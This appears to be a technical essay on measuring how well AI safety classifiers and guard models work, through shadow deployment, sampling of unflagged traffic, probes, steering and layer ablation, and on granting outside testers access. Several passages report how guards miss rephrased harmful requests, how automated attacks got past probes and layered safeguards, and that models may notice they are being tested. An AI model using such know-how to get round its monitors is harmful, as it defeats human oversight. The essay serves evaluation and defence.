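Shadow deployment tests a guard on live traffic instead of stored traffic. Cunningham and colleagues ran the final version of Constitutional Classifiers++ this way on Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. The guard flagged 0.05% of traffic, compared with the 0.38% that Anthropic had reported for the original Constitutional Classifiers earlier in 2025.

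The new architecture may account for little of this drop. Cunningham and colleagues built their own version of the older design, with separate input and output classifiers, and it refused only 0.073% of production traffic. If the figures are comparable, more than 90% of the improvement came before the redesign, perhaps from different thresholds, training data or traffic. The single exchange classifier (0.038%) and the cascade of two text classifiers (0.036%) both had lower refusal rates than the final version, though they used far more computing power.

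The paper treats the lower flag rate as a lower false-positive rate, but the two are not the same. If b is the share of traffic that is harmful,

flag rate = b × recall + (1 − b) × false-alarm rate

A lower flag rate may therefore mean fewer false alarms or more misses, as with the fall in Fable 5's biology fallbacks. Even without labels, though, the flag rate gives a useful upper limit on the false-alarm rate, because false alarms can't outnumber flags. If a classifier flags 500 of a million exchanges, its false-alarm rate is at most about 0.05%.

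Comparing versions requires the labels. The final version flagged about 140 more exchanges per million than the text cascade. Those could be false alarms or attacks that the cascade would have missed. Reviewers could find out by labelling a sample of flags from each version, which takes little work because there are so few flags.

The flag rate may also change once the guard starts to act. In shadow deployment, users never notice a flag, so they don't rephrase the question and send it again. After launch, one user rephrasing a blocked question could produce several flags. And if an older guard is enforcing during the test, the shadow guard may not receive the answers that the older one prevents.

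### Finding misses in unflagged traffic

Labelling flagged traffic never reveals misses, because they are all in the traffic the guard let through. That traffic is enormous and almost all harmless.

Suppose a guard flags 500 answers and lets through a million others that it received in full, 100 of which are harmful. Reviewers have time to label 2,000 of the answers it let through. If they choose at random, they will find 0.2 harmful answers on average and have an 82% chance of finding none. Finding none is compatible with up to about 1,500 misses. If they find one, they will estimate that the guard missed 500.

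The reviewers could instead label a larger share of the answers with higher scores, where misses should be more common.

| Score | Unflagged answers | Labelled | Harmful answers found | Weight | Estimated misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.5 | 1,000 | 500 | 30 | 2 | 60 |
| 0.01 to 0.1 | 20,000 | 500 | 1 | 40 | 40 |
| Below 0.01 | 979,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 979 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 2,000 | 31 | | 100 |

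The sample deliberately contains too many high-scoring answers, so the reviewers have to correct for this. Each answer gets a weight of 1/p, where p is its chance of selection. In the top band, the reviewers labelled half of the answers, so each harmful one stands for two. The estimate is the sum of the weights of the harmful answers found:

30 × 2 + 1 × 40 + 0 × 979 = 100

Anyone who forgot the weights would see 31 harmful answers in 2,000, or 1.55%, and estimate 15,500 misses in the million.

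The estimate in this example matches the true number, which would rarely happen with a real sample. The estimate for the top band is fairly precise, with a 95% range of about 45 to 75 misses. The middle band's estimate depends on a single harmful answer, so its range is about 1 to 220. In the bottom band, all 1,000 labels were clean, but that is still consistent with as many as roughly 2,900 misses. Finding one harmful answer there would have raised the total estimate from 100 to 1,079.

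This greatly affects recall. If reviewers confirm that 300 of the 500 flagged answers were harmful, the estimated recall is 300/400, or 75%. Another 2,900 misses in the bottom band would lower it to about 9%.

Weighted sampling is therefore much better at finding near misses, and those 31 examples would be useful for retraining. It is worse at ruling out harmful answers among those the guard scored as completely safe, because it selects fewer of those for labeling. A random sample of 2,000 with no harmful answers would have given a tighter upper bound on the total.

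A second classifier can help if it makes different errors from the first. Probes and text classifiers tend to differ in this way, so an answer that the text classifier scores near zero and the probe scores high is a good candidate for review. Reviewers can sample such answers at a higher rate and correct for it in the same way.

Labelling errors also have a large effect on the estimate at low scores. If reviewers mislabel one in 1,000 harmless answers as harmful, the bottom band will produce one false miss on average, which adds 979 to the estimate. A second reviewer should check every answer labelled harmful in that band.

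### Offline and online evaluation

On November 16, 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a model card, a document on how a model works and performs, for an image classifier that detects child sexual abuse material. The card covers offline and online evaluation separately. An offline evaluation uses a fully labeled test set, so it can measure recall. An online evaluation uses real traffic, where reviewers usually label only what the classifier flags. Those labels can show how often flags are right, but measuring recall also requires searching the unflagged traffic.

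*OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) welcomes the disclosure because developers have published very little evidence of how well such classifiers work. Organisations that use these classifiers need this information to set thresholds and decide when a person should review an image.

One offline result shows why labelled sets are necessary. The main signal flagged about 61.3% of the positive images tagged as showing Black children, and between 84.5% and 90.3% of those in the other reported racial groups. Online precision, the share of flagged images from real traffic that reviewers confirm, could not have revealed this gap, because reviewers never see the images the classifier misses. But Rodriguez and colleagues point out that the offline result indicates unequal protection in practice only "if the test set is true to life".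 They also note that US racial categories don't measure physical characteristics, so the tags are a rough guide to what causes the gap.

OpenAI's early partners reported different measures of its CSAM classifier, which are easy to confuse. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), reviewers at the AI media company fal confirmed 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags as new abuse material. This figure is online precision at one company and one confidence level, not the share of abusive images the classifier finds. Precision would be lower on a service where such images are rarer. Another partner, SafetyKit, reported that the classifier detected 90% of cases in one category, which is recall. A third, invideo AI, reported that one in four flagged cases led to a ban, a rate that depends on the company's rules for bans as well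 as on the classifier.

OpenAI also compared the new classifier with its existing tool on images that users had uploaded. It estimated that the new one would flag 48% fewer images and find roughly the same number of abusive ones. OpenAI didn't need to know the total number of abusive images to compare the tools' recall. If each tool finds 200, their recall is equal whether the total was 250 or 2,000, but the comparison can't show whether that recall is high or low.

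UA.News' *OpenAI unveils tool to detect child sexual abuse material* reported the result as 48% fewer images falsely flagged, which confuses all flags with false alarms. Suppose the old tool flagged 1,000 images, of which 200 were abusive, and the new one flagged 520, also including 200 abusive images. Flags would fall by 48%, but false alarms would fall by 60%, from 800 to 320, so the article's figure would understate the improvement in this example. Precision would rise from 20% to 38%, which fits OpenAI's statement that flagged images were about twice as likely to contain abuse.

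### Privacy and data retention

Replay and sampling both need stored content, but possessing child sexual abuse images is a crime in most countries. OpenAI therefore relied on a partnership with the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a US nonprofit, to train and evaluate its classifier on access-controlled data from past cases. Reviewing such images can also harm reviewers' mental health, which is a reason not to label large samples.

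For ordinary business traffic, the main obstacle to testing with logs is zero data retention, a contract term under which the AI company doesn't keep the customer's prompts and answers. A guard can still run under such a contract, and Anthropic's *Covered Models* confirms that the company's real-time classifiers apply to all traffic, whatever the retention terms. But once the content is gone, nobody can replay an exchange or check whether a low-scoring answer was harmful.

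Anthropic restricts zero data retention for its most capable models, including Fable 5 and its successors, because some misuse can be detected only across many requests. By default, it keeps prompts and answers for at least 30 days on every cloud platform that offers the models. It then deletes them automatically unless a safety investigation or the law requires it to keep them longer.

Thirty days is a short time to keep logs for testing. If a tester reports a harmful answer after six weeks, Anthropic may no longer have the exchange, so testers should keep their own copies with the request identifiers. A developer who finishes a new guard in November can replay little traffic from before October, and a rare kind of attack may not appear in the logs that remain.

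Some traffic is missing from the stored data. For a limited time, eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero data retention for their own internal business applications. A miss rate measured on the remaining traffic may not apply to these customers, whose requests probably differ from the general public's. An operator who publishes such a rate should state what share of traffic it excludes.

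Hashes can help here if the contract allows the operator to keep them. A customer who finds a harmful answer can send the operator a copy, and the operator can compare its hash with the stored one to confirm that the guard received the same text. This works only for answers that somebody has noticed.

Anthropic's longer-term response is Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it is introducing in phases from autumn 2026. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports the company's claim that the system can provide protection equivalent to zero data retention while still letting Anthropic police misuse. eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* quotes Anthropic as saying that the customer, not Anthropic, controls the cloud infrastructure that holds the data.

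Customers who won't let an AI company keep their data could store the exchanges themselves, which could make replay possible again. This would work only if Anthropic or an outside tester were allowed to run a guard on the stored exchanges. A customer who misuses the model might then control the evidence, but if Anthropic kept a hash of each exchange, it could at least detect altered or deleted records.

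## Testing with the classifier's scores, weights and activations

Logs record how a guard scored the content it received. With white-box access, the tester can also choose the content, change it and examine how the guard produced the score. There are several levels of this access, and each lets the tester answer a different question.

| Access | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Running the guard alone | Does the guard flag this content when it receives it? |
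| Its score | Is the threshold badly set, or does the guard rank harmful content below harmless content? |
| Its policy and a description of its training | Does the rule omit this harm, or did the classifier fail to learn the rule? |
| Its weights and activations | Which features of the content carry the decision? |
| Switching single layers off | How much does each layer add to the whole system? |

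### Running the guard alone

If the tester runs a guard alone, no other layer can stop the content first, so masking disappears. In the 1,000-request example, the output guard received only 15 harmful answers. At that rate, it would take 20,000 requests to test the guard on 300 harmful answers, but a tester running it alone could give it all 300 directly.

To run a linear probe, the tester also needs the model it protects, in the same version.

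The text a tester gives the guard may also differ from what it receives in production, where other software may shorten an answer, strip its formatting or add the conversation around it. Small differences can change the results a lot. In *BioRefusalAudit*, DeLeeuw (2026) gave 75 biology prompts to Gemma 4 E2B, a small open model from Google. The model refused 65 of them when the test software included the standard markers for the start and end of the user's turn, and none when the software left them out. It also refused none when the software cut its answers off at 80 tokens. These were a language model's own refusals, not a guard's decisions, but many guards are language models and could be just as sensitive.

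White-box access therefore can't show whether the guard in the live system received a given text. If a guard flags a harmful answer when the tester runs the guard alone, but the live system delivered that answer, only the logs can show why. The tester should also check that the guard's version and threshold match those in the logs, since a developer may hand over a newer copy than the one in service.

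### Threshold or ranking

In this invented example, two guards flag anything that scores above 0.5.

| Item | Guard A | Guard B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful 1 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Harmful 2 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Harmful 3 | 0.41 | 0.12 |
| Harmful 4 | 0.36 | 0.07 |
| Harmless 1 | 0.22 | 0.44 |
| Harmless 2 | 0.15 | 0.31 |
| Harmless 3 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Harmless 4 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

Both guards miss the third and fourth harmful items and raise no false alarms, so a tester who saw only verdicts could not tell them apart. Guard A scores every harmful item above every harmless one, so lowering its threshold to 0.3 would catch both misses without flagging anything harmless. Guard B scores the two missed items below three of the four harmless ones, so a threshold low enough to catch both, below 0.07, would also flag those three. Its AUC is 0.63, compared with 1 for guard A. Changing the threshold cannot fix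 guard B, so it needs retraining or more information, such as the conversation that led to the answer.

Four harmless items are far too few to choose a threshold. If 2% of ordinary traffic scored between 0.3 and 0.5 on guard A, lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 would add 20 false alarms per thousand ordinary requests, and the operator might reasonably keep it at 0.5.

Karne found that real guards can have guard B's problem. The test included 344 harmful requests that the target model answered in some wordings and refused in others. The four text guards let more than a third of these requests through, even when their thresholds were set to flag 10% of ordinary prompts. Few operators would accept flagging that many.

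Some guards return only the word "safe" or "unsafe". If the guard is a language model, a tester with the weights can still get a score, because the network assigns a probability to each word before it outputs one.

### The rule and the training data

A classifier that gives a harmful item a low score may be following its policy correctly. People who know the subject can check by comparing each missed item with the written policy. If the policy doesn't cover the item, the developer has to change the policy. Otherwise, the classifier has failed to learn or apply it.

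Testers can most easily confirm that a missing rule caused a miss when the guard takes its policy as an input. They add the rule and run the same item again. If the guard now flags the item, the missing rule was probably the cause. A guard with its policy trained in has to be trained on new examples before testers can make the same comparison.

When the policy does cover the item, the training data may explain the miss. Karne retrained Qwen3Guard on different selections of examples and each time reset the threshold so that it flagged 1% of ordinary prompts. The table shows recall on new harmful requests that the target model answered, in the wording that was hardest for the guards.

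| Training examples added | Recall | False alarms on harmless requests in the same wording | False alarms on harmless requests with an alarming word |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| Harmful requests in their original wording | 42% | 0.2% | 13.7% |
| Harmful requests in three wordings | 98% | 16.1% | 11.2% |
| Harmful and harmless requests in three wordings | 89% | 1.1% | 9.4% |

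The third version looks excellent on harmful requests, but it had learned to treat the wording itself as a sign of harm. Adding harmless requests in the same wordings mostly fixed this. The last column shows a different shortcut, which appeared with all three selections. The harmful examples contained words such as "kill" and the harmless ones didn't, so the guard tended to treat questions like how to kill (stop) a Python process as harmful.

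A tester who reads a description of the training data can therefore look for any style or vocabulary that appears under only one label, and write matched pairs to test for that shortcut. A developer's statement that it added safe examples resembling harmful ones is not much reassurance, because when Karne added 1,350 such examples to the data in the table's second row, recall fell from 42% to about 4%. These results all come from research versions of an open guard, so a commercial guard may have different shortcuts.

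### Formal verification of three guards

A test covers only the items that someone tried. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) used the weights of three guards to try to prove something about a whole region of harmful content. They trained these guards to detect toxic language, starting from the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, so the findings concern research models, not deployed guards.

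The proof is possible because the last step of each guard is simple. The network turns a message into a list of activations x, and the final step computes z = w·x + b and converts it to a score. The team ran 10,000 harmful messages through each guard and drew a box around the resulting activations, after rotating the axes to make the box fit tightly. Within the box, activation i lies between a lower limit lᵢ and an upper limit uᵢ. The lowest z anywhere in the box is

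z_min = Σ min(wᵢlᵢ, wᵢuᵢ) + b

If σ(z_min) is above the threshold, the guard flags every point in the box, including all those that nobody tested.

Suppose there are only two activations, with weights 2 and −1 and b = 0. The first ranges from 1 to 3 and the second from 0 to 4. The lowest z is 2 × 1 − 1 × 4 = −2, which gives a score of 0.12. This is below the threshold of 0.5, so the proof fails. However, the failure occurs at a corner of the box, where the first activation is 1 and the second is 4, and there may be no message that produces both values.

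| Guard | Harmful test messages flagged | Harmless test messages flagged | Proof for the box | Estimated share of harmful content above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86 of 100 | 6 of 100 | Failed | 55% |
| GPT-2 | 85 of 100 | 25 of 100 | Failed | 90% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100 of 100 | 3 of 100 | Failed | 80% |

The proof failed for all three guards, whether Kezins and colleagues used one box or several smaller ones. It also failed when they lowered the threshold enough to catch every harmful test message. They conclude that each guard has safety holes that good test scores had hidden.

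The team could not turn the failing points back into text, so they checked the messages they had used to draw the boxes. Several of these already scored below the threshold, some as low as 0.002. These misses are evidence that the holes are real, as the team says, but they also make the proof unnecessary, because a box that contains a missed message is bound to fail. The result means only that each guard missed some of 10,000 harmful messages, which the team could have learned by scoring them. It doesn't conflict with the Llama guard's perfect test result, because a guard with a 3% miss rate, or 300 misses in 10,000 messages, could still get through 100 items without a miss.

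The last column comes from a second method, which fits a statistical distribution to the harmful activations and calculates how much of it lies above the threshold. Its estimates for BERT and Llama are far below measured recall, so the low values may come more from a poor fit than from a weak guard. The lower threshold raised BERT's estimated share to 100%, but it also raised false alarms on the test set from 6 to 59 out of 100.

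Even a successful proof for the Llama guard would have left out most harmful messages, because the guard's single box contained only 23% of new ones. The method also checks only the guard's final step, and only for toxicity. It might be more useful on boxes from which the developer has removed the known misses, since a failure there would at least give the developer new information.

### Reading a model's activations

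A language model's activations might reveal harm that a text-only guard misses. Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026), in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, tested this with a research detector, HERALD. For each layer of the model, HERALD learns the direction in the activations that best separates harmful prompts from harmless ones, then measures how far a new prompt's activations point that way. Harmful prompts tended to move steadily further in the harmful direction from layer to layer, while harmless ones stayed flat or wavered. HERALD summarises this path in seven numbers and passes them to a very small classifier.

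The comparison covered eight public benchmarks and four text-only guards. The researchers ran HERALD on four open models and reported F1, which combines precision and recall and reaches 100 only if both are perfect.

| Detector | Average F1 | F1 on a jailbreak benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| HERALD on OLMo2-7B | 89.3 | 98.4 |
| HERALD on Llama-3.1-8B | 86.3 | 95.8 |
| HERALD on Mistral-7B | 86.3 | 94.3 |
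| HERALD on Qwen3-8B | 84.7 | 92.1 |
| Best text-only guard | 87.8 | 96.9 |

Mohammad and Bayazıt write that HERALD beat all four guards on jailbreaks with every model, but their figures show this only for OLMo2. HERALD also had the best average only on OLMo2, and even there it trailed the best guard on three of the eight benchmarks. The path through the network adds little to the final layer, which averaged 87.8 alone. More worryingly, HERALD still scored 79.9 when the researchers replaced its learned directions with random ones. Two of the four text guards averaged less than that, so a high F1 on these benchmarks may not require much understanding of harm.

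HERALD's main advantage, like that of a linear probe, is that it takes little compute. Karne's comparison gives less reason to expect better detection. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, three detectors that read the target model's activations caught 21% to 24% of the answered requests in the hardest wording, while the four text guards caught 4% to 55%.

Activation detectors can also do well on ordinary prompts and fail under attack. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) trained a probe that separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUC of 0.93, yet it blocked none of the prompts that their automated attack produced. Another probe, on an earlier network layer, was better at separating two collections of harmless text than at separating harmful from harmless text, apparently because it had learned to recognise the source of a prompt.

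### BioRefusalAudit

A probe reduces a model's activations to one number, which doesn't show what ideas they represent. A sparse autoencoder is meant to describe the activations more fully. It is a second network that learns to rebuild the activations h as a sum of features, h ≈ Σ fᵢdᵢ, where dᵢ is the direction of feature i and fᵢ is how active the feature is. There may be thousands of features, but training pushes most of the fᵢ to zero for any given text. Ideally, the few features that remain active correspond to recognisable ideas such as "virus" or "refusal".

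DeLeeuw used sparse autoencoders to check whether a model's refusals match what happens inside it. The project took one hackathon weekend and examined refusals by small open models themselves, not by a guard model. DeLeeuw sorted the autoencoder features into five groups, including hazardous vocabulary and refusal, then recorded which groups were active as Gemma 2 2B responded to 300 biology prompts.

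The model refused 67 of the 100 most hazardous prompts, and the hazard features stayed active during 39 of those refusals. DeLeeuw treats this as a sign of shallow refusal that a change in framing might undo. It could equally be normal, since a model presumably has to recognise a hazard to refuse it. The other main result, which is easier to interpret, is that the "refusal" features were active on 82 of the 100 harmless biology prompts even though the model answered them. As DeLeeuw suggests, these features may be detecting biology.

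DeLeeuw also calculated a divergence score, D = 1 − cos(f, Tᵀs), where f is the activity of the five feature groups, s is the label a judge gave the response, and T maps between the two. On Gemma 4, D averaged 0.896 for answers and 0.249 for refusals, with no overlap. DeLeeuw calls this the cleanest sign that D can distinguish answers from refusals using the model's internal activity. However, because the formula includes the label, D would take one value for answers and another for refusals even if f were identical for every prompt. The scores hardly varied within each group (the standard deviations were 0.001 and 0.004), so the label may account for most of the gap.

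DeLeeuw also reports that, on Gemma 2, a version of T fitted to differently phrased prompts reversed the order of the risk levels, and many of the selected features represented general technical vocabulary. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) likewise reports that individual features are hard to interpret as explanations of behaviour. BioRefusalAudit is best read as a demonstration of a method that someone could apply to a guard, but it has not yet produced findings about any guard.

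### From correlation to cause

A correctly labeled feature may still play no part in the classifier's decision. When two features always appear together in flagged requests, testers can change one and rerun the rest of the network to see which one the classifier uses. Recording more activations won't show this.

Two common ways to change a classifier's activations are ablation and steering. Ablation removes a feature's contribution, so the activations h become h − fᵢdᵢ. If the verdict changes, the classifier was probably using the feature. Steering adds a chosen direction v, giving h + αv, where α sets the strength of the push. Both methods need a control, usually a random feature or a random direction of the same size, because any large enough disturbance can change a verdict.

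*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) used ablation to test a probe that predicts whether Gemma 2 9B will call a statement true or false. Only 2 of the 16 features that the probe weighted most heavily were among the 16 to which the model's answer was most sensitive. Removing 16 features important to both the probe and the model changed 13% of the answers, compared with 6% for 16 features important only to the probe and 1% for 16 random ones. The probe can therefore predict the answer partly from features that have little to do with producing it. The gap between the first two groups was smaller (12.2% against 8.5%) when the team chose the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half. This was a research model answering factual questions, but the same check works on a guard.

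Karne tested Qwen3Guard, an open guard, by steering its activations. Karne measured the average change in the activations when the same request became blunter, then added that change while the guard processed requests that the target model had answered, leaving the text unchanged.

| Strength of the push, as a share of the average change | Requests flagged | Flagged with a random direction |
|---|---|---|
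| None | 26% | 26% |
| One fifth | 57% | 28% |
| One half | 91% | 28% |
| Full | 100% | 26% |

The random direction had almost no effect, so the size of the push can't explain the result. Karne then removed the part of the direction that coincided with the guard's measure of harm, and the half-strength push still raised the flag rate to 57%. A direction computed entirely from harmless requests raised it to 70%. These results are good but not conclusive evidence that bluntness influences the verdict separately from harm. The guard may represent harm in other directions that Karne did not remove, and a push can produce activations that no real text would.

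### Switching layers off

Everything above concerns a single guard. To measure what one layer adds to a system, the tester runs the same items through the full system and again with that layer switched off, in a test environment that serves no users. The layer's contribution is the increase in harmful answers delivered when it is off.

This can be much smaller than the layer's recall. Suppose two guards each miss 20 of 100 harmful answers. If their errors were independent, they would both miss about 4. In general, the share that both miss is

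p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the guards' misses. With ρ = 0.5, they both miss 12. Switching off either guard raises the number of leaks from 12 to 20, so each appears to add only 8 stops. But switching off both raises it to 100. A developer who tested the guards one at a time and removed both as nearly useless would lose 88 stops, so it is worth testing pairs as well.

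Karne found that 15 of 21 pairs of detectors missed requests together more often than independent errors would predict. The best pair let through 108 of the 344 requests whose answer depended on wording, while the best single guard let through 153. The pair flagged 1.8% of ordinary prompts. With its threshold loosened to flag the same share, the single guard let through 116, so most of the pair's gain came from allowing more false alarms. An ablation that ignores false alarms will therefore make almost any extra guard look useful.

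Measuring layers separately and calculating what they would do together can also be misleading. Alotaibi and Ahmed built a research system from published techniques, with seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an older open model with weak safety training. The safeguards included a guard model, two probes and a method that compares the model's responses to several altered copies of a prompt. From separate measurements, the researchers predicted that the combined system would refuse 60% of harmless test prompts, but it refused 83%. They also underestimated how many attacks would succeed. One reason such predictions can fail is that some safeguards change the prompt, so later ones receive different text than they did when tested alone.

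The guard model alone cut the first attack's success rate from 74% to 3%, while five of the other six layers made no measurable difference. The guard model let through 19% of attacks of a second kind. A layer's measured contribution therefore depends on both the attack and the other layers, so the developer has to repeat the ablation when either changes.

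## Getting access, and what it costs

An outside tester needs the developer's agreement for anything beyond an ordinary account, and developers have good reasons to refuse. They are more likely to agree if the tester names one claim and asks only for the access needed to test it. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) calls this "minimal sufficient access".

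### Asking for the least access

Sometimes very little access is enough. In the 1,000-request example, the output guard blocked 12 harmful answers, and 8 others reached the user. A tester who knew which layer had stopped each request could place the guard's recall only between 60% and 100%, without knowing which of those 8 the guard had received. Someone on the developer's staff could look up the eight request identifiers and answer yes or no for each. Three answers would be yes, so the recall is 12/15, or 80%. The tester doesn't need to see any scores, thresholds or user conversations to learn this.

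The tester has to trust the staff's reply, but can partly check it by asking about all 20 harmful answers, including the 12 that the guard must have received because it blocked them. If the staff report any of those 12 as not received, the log or the lookup is faulty. This check would not expose a developer who lied about the other 8, so a tester who doubts the developer's honesty has to see the records directly.

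| Claim to test | Access needed | What the developer risks | How to reduce the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system on sale stops these requests | An ordinary account and permission to test | Others copy a method that works | Staged disclosure: the developer first, the public after the fix |
| The output guard runs on every route | Log records of the tester's own requests | The records reveal how the safeguards fit together | A query interface that returns only those records |
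| The guard misses under 1% of the harmful answers it receives | The guard alone, returning verdicts | Someone uses it to rehearse attacks | The guard stays on the developer's servers, with a limit on calls |
| A lower threshold would fix the misses | Scores for a fixed set of items | Scores show how close an attack came | The developer releases scores only after the tester has submitted every item |
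| The guard misses little in real traffic | A labelled sample of user conversations | Users lose privacy | Redacted text, or developer staff who run the tester's queries and return counts |
| The guard reacts to wording instead of harm | Weights or activations | Theft of the guard | On-site work, or an interface that doesn't allow copying |
| Removing one layer would let through more harm | A test copy with that layer off | The model produces dangerous answers, or an agent acts on them | An isolated environment with live monitoring |

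Each of these precautions has limits. Redaction works well for names and addresses, but if the developer also removes the hazardous details, the tester can't judge whether an answer was harmful. On-site work makes copying harder, but the developer may have to screen and escort visitors. Secure enclaves are protected computing environments that let two parties work on data without revealing it to each other. They require everyone to be online at once, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026).

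Access also has to last long enough to be useful. Charnock and colleagues treat time as a separate part of access, alongside the model and information about it, and note that two outside evaluators had less than a week to examine Claude Sonnet 4.5. If two experts each label 300 answers at five minutes per answer, each needs 25 hours before they discuss any disagreements, which would leave little time in a week to investigate anything surprising.

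Testers also need to protect their test items, since a developer that stores them could train on them. *UK AISI early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* therefore suggests that the developer might not log an evaluator's prompts at all. That would be self-defeating when testing a guard, because without a log nobody can tell a miss from a gap in coverage. It would be better to log hashes, scores and actions, and delete the text when the test ends.

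### The case for deeper access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) made the fullest early case for giving auditors more access. Its argument about diagnosis applies most directly to guards. Engineers usually trace a fault by examining a system's parts separately, but auditors with only black-box access can't examine input and output filters this way. If they find a harmful answer, they can give it to the developer as a training example, but training on it may not fix the underlying problem.

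Black-box results also depend on which inputs the auditor thinks to try. A developer who knows the test can change the system's behaviour on those inputs without fixing the underlying flaw. Auditors with the weights can search for failures more efficiently and use methods that don't work from outside. If those methods also find no failures, that is better evidence of robustness than a failed black-box attack.

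Casper and colleagues also want auditors to have "outside-the-box" access, meaning code, documentation, training data, deployment details and the developer's own test results. This helps auditors choose useful tests and trace faults to development decisions. For a guard, it would include the written policy, which a tester needs to tell misses from requests the policy allows.

Later proposals add to this case. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, argue that evaluators of general-purpose AI have to understand a model's internals to uncover hidden risks and check that it meets ethical and regulatory standards. Charnock and colleagues expect deeper access to reveal dangers that black-box tests miss. They also expect evaluators with more time and context to overstate fewer dangers, which would benefit the developer. Apollo Research (2026) adds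 that models may notice they are being tested, sometimes without mentioning it in their written reasoning, and wants white-box access so that evaluators can detect and counteract this. This reason seems important for testing a model's own refusals, but much less so for testing a small classifier that only scores text.

Most of these arguments concern audits of whole language models. For guards, they seem to justify access to logs and isolated runs much more clearly than access to weights, because the logs and runs are enough to tell a miss from a gap in coverage.

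### The case against

The strongest objection to wider access is that information that helps a tester find weaknesses would help an attacker just as much. Charnock and colleagues favour wider access but accept that evaluators with access to safety classifiers would learn where the classifiers are vulnerable and how to get round them. A leak or a dishonest evaluator could then do real damage. Even an honest evaluator who works for several companies may unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another.

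Every additional evaluator is another organisation for hackers to attack. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), published by the British security think tank RUSI, examines this problem. Compare the Cloud's *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps* quotes Hurel's view that the risks, which include exploitation by state-sponsored groups, "remain poorly mapped and inadequately standardised". A developer may reasonably hesitate to give details of its safeguards to an organisation whose security it can't check.

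Log access can also violate the privacy of people who have done nothing wrong. In the earlier example of sampling unflagged traffic, reviewers labelled 2,000 answers and found 31 harmful ones, so they also read 1,969 harmless ones, some of which might have concerned an illness or a business plan. Those users had agreed to share their conversations with an AI company, but not necessarily with outside researchers. A larger sample would give a better estimate of recall but expose more people.

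Giving outsiders access can also expose trade secrets. A guard's policy and training examples take a lot of work to produce, and a competitor could copy them. Even limited access can reveal more than the developer intended. Charnock and colleagues cite research showing that outsiders can use a language model's output probabilities to work out its size and details of its architecture. Supervising evaluators also takes staff time that might otherwise go to improving the safeguards.

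The last objection is that deep access makes a test less realistic. Real attackers don't see scores or logs, and the developer bans them if it catches them. A tester without these restrictions may find a failure that no attacker would reach, and the developer may then spend weeks fixing it while easier attacks still work. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) partly supports this. UK AISI had access to non-public tools and information, and OpenAI had switched off account bans. OpenAI says some of the failures UK AISI found would have been much harder for a malicious user to find. By the end of the most intensive period, developing an attack that worked against the whole system set off many moderation flags, which would probably have led to a ban.

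This is a good reason to test under both conditions, but not to refuse deeper access. A tester can use the logs to find a weakness, record how many flags the search set off, and then check whether the finished method works from an ordinary account. If the search set off 400 flags and the developer bans an account after 20, an attacker would have lost 20 accounts developing the same method, though anyone who later copied it might lose none.

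The objections about security and privacy are harder to answer, but their strength depends on what the tester asks for. They are strong reasons not to send an outside laboratory a guard's weights or a month of user conversations, but they hardly apply to eight yes-or-no answers about the tester's own requests.

Charnock and colleagues conclude that the benefits of wider access might outweigh the drawbacks, partly because companies often submit to outside evaluations that no law requires. That argument is weak because the companies chose how much access to give and usually limited it. We can infer little from their willingness about whether they would find deeper access worthwhile.

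### What developers have granted

In September 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each described the access they had given government testers. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) lists what the company gave UK AISI and CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. (CAISI has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.) OpenAI lists the access it gave UK AISI to test its safeguards against biological misuse.

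| Kind of access | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards before release | Prototypes | Prototypes |
| Models with fewer safeguards | Versions from unprotected to fully protected | Versions with some guardrails removed |
| Policy | Detailed content policy, including specific prohibited requests | Internal guidance on biological misuse |
| How the guard reached its verdict | Classifier scores | The monitor's written reasoning |
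| Other help | Safeguard architecture and known vulnerabilities | Single safeguards and account bans switched off on request |

This is much more than black-box access, although neither list includes a guard's weights or activations. The accounts come from the companies themselves, but AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that both provided non-public tools and details of their safeguards.

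OpenAI's account also gives some evidence that the access helped with diagnosis. AISI's work led to more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product, some by correcting how it enforced its policies, and some by training its classifiers. AISI also found configurations in which malicious content could enter or leave the system without triggering moderation.

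The arrangements were voluntary, as they are for most outside testing. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice asks the companies that sign it to give external evaluators "appropriate" access to models, information and time. Charnock and colleagues report that access can count as appropriate if it follows best practice, the state of the art or a more innovative process. They propose a level of access for each:

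| Standard in the Code | Proposed access |
|---|---|
| Best practice | Black-box, with minimal information |
| State of the art | Limited access to internals, with substantial information |
| More innovative | White-box, with comprehensive information |

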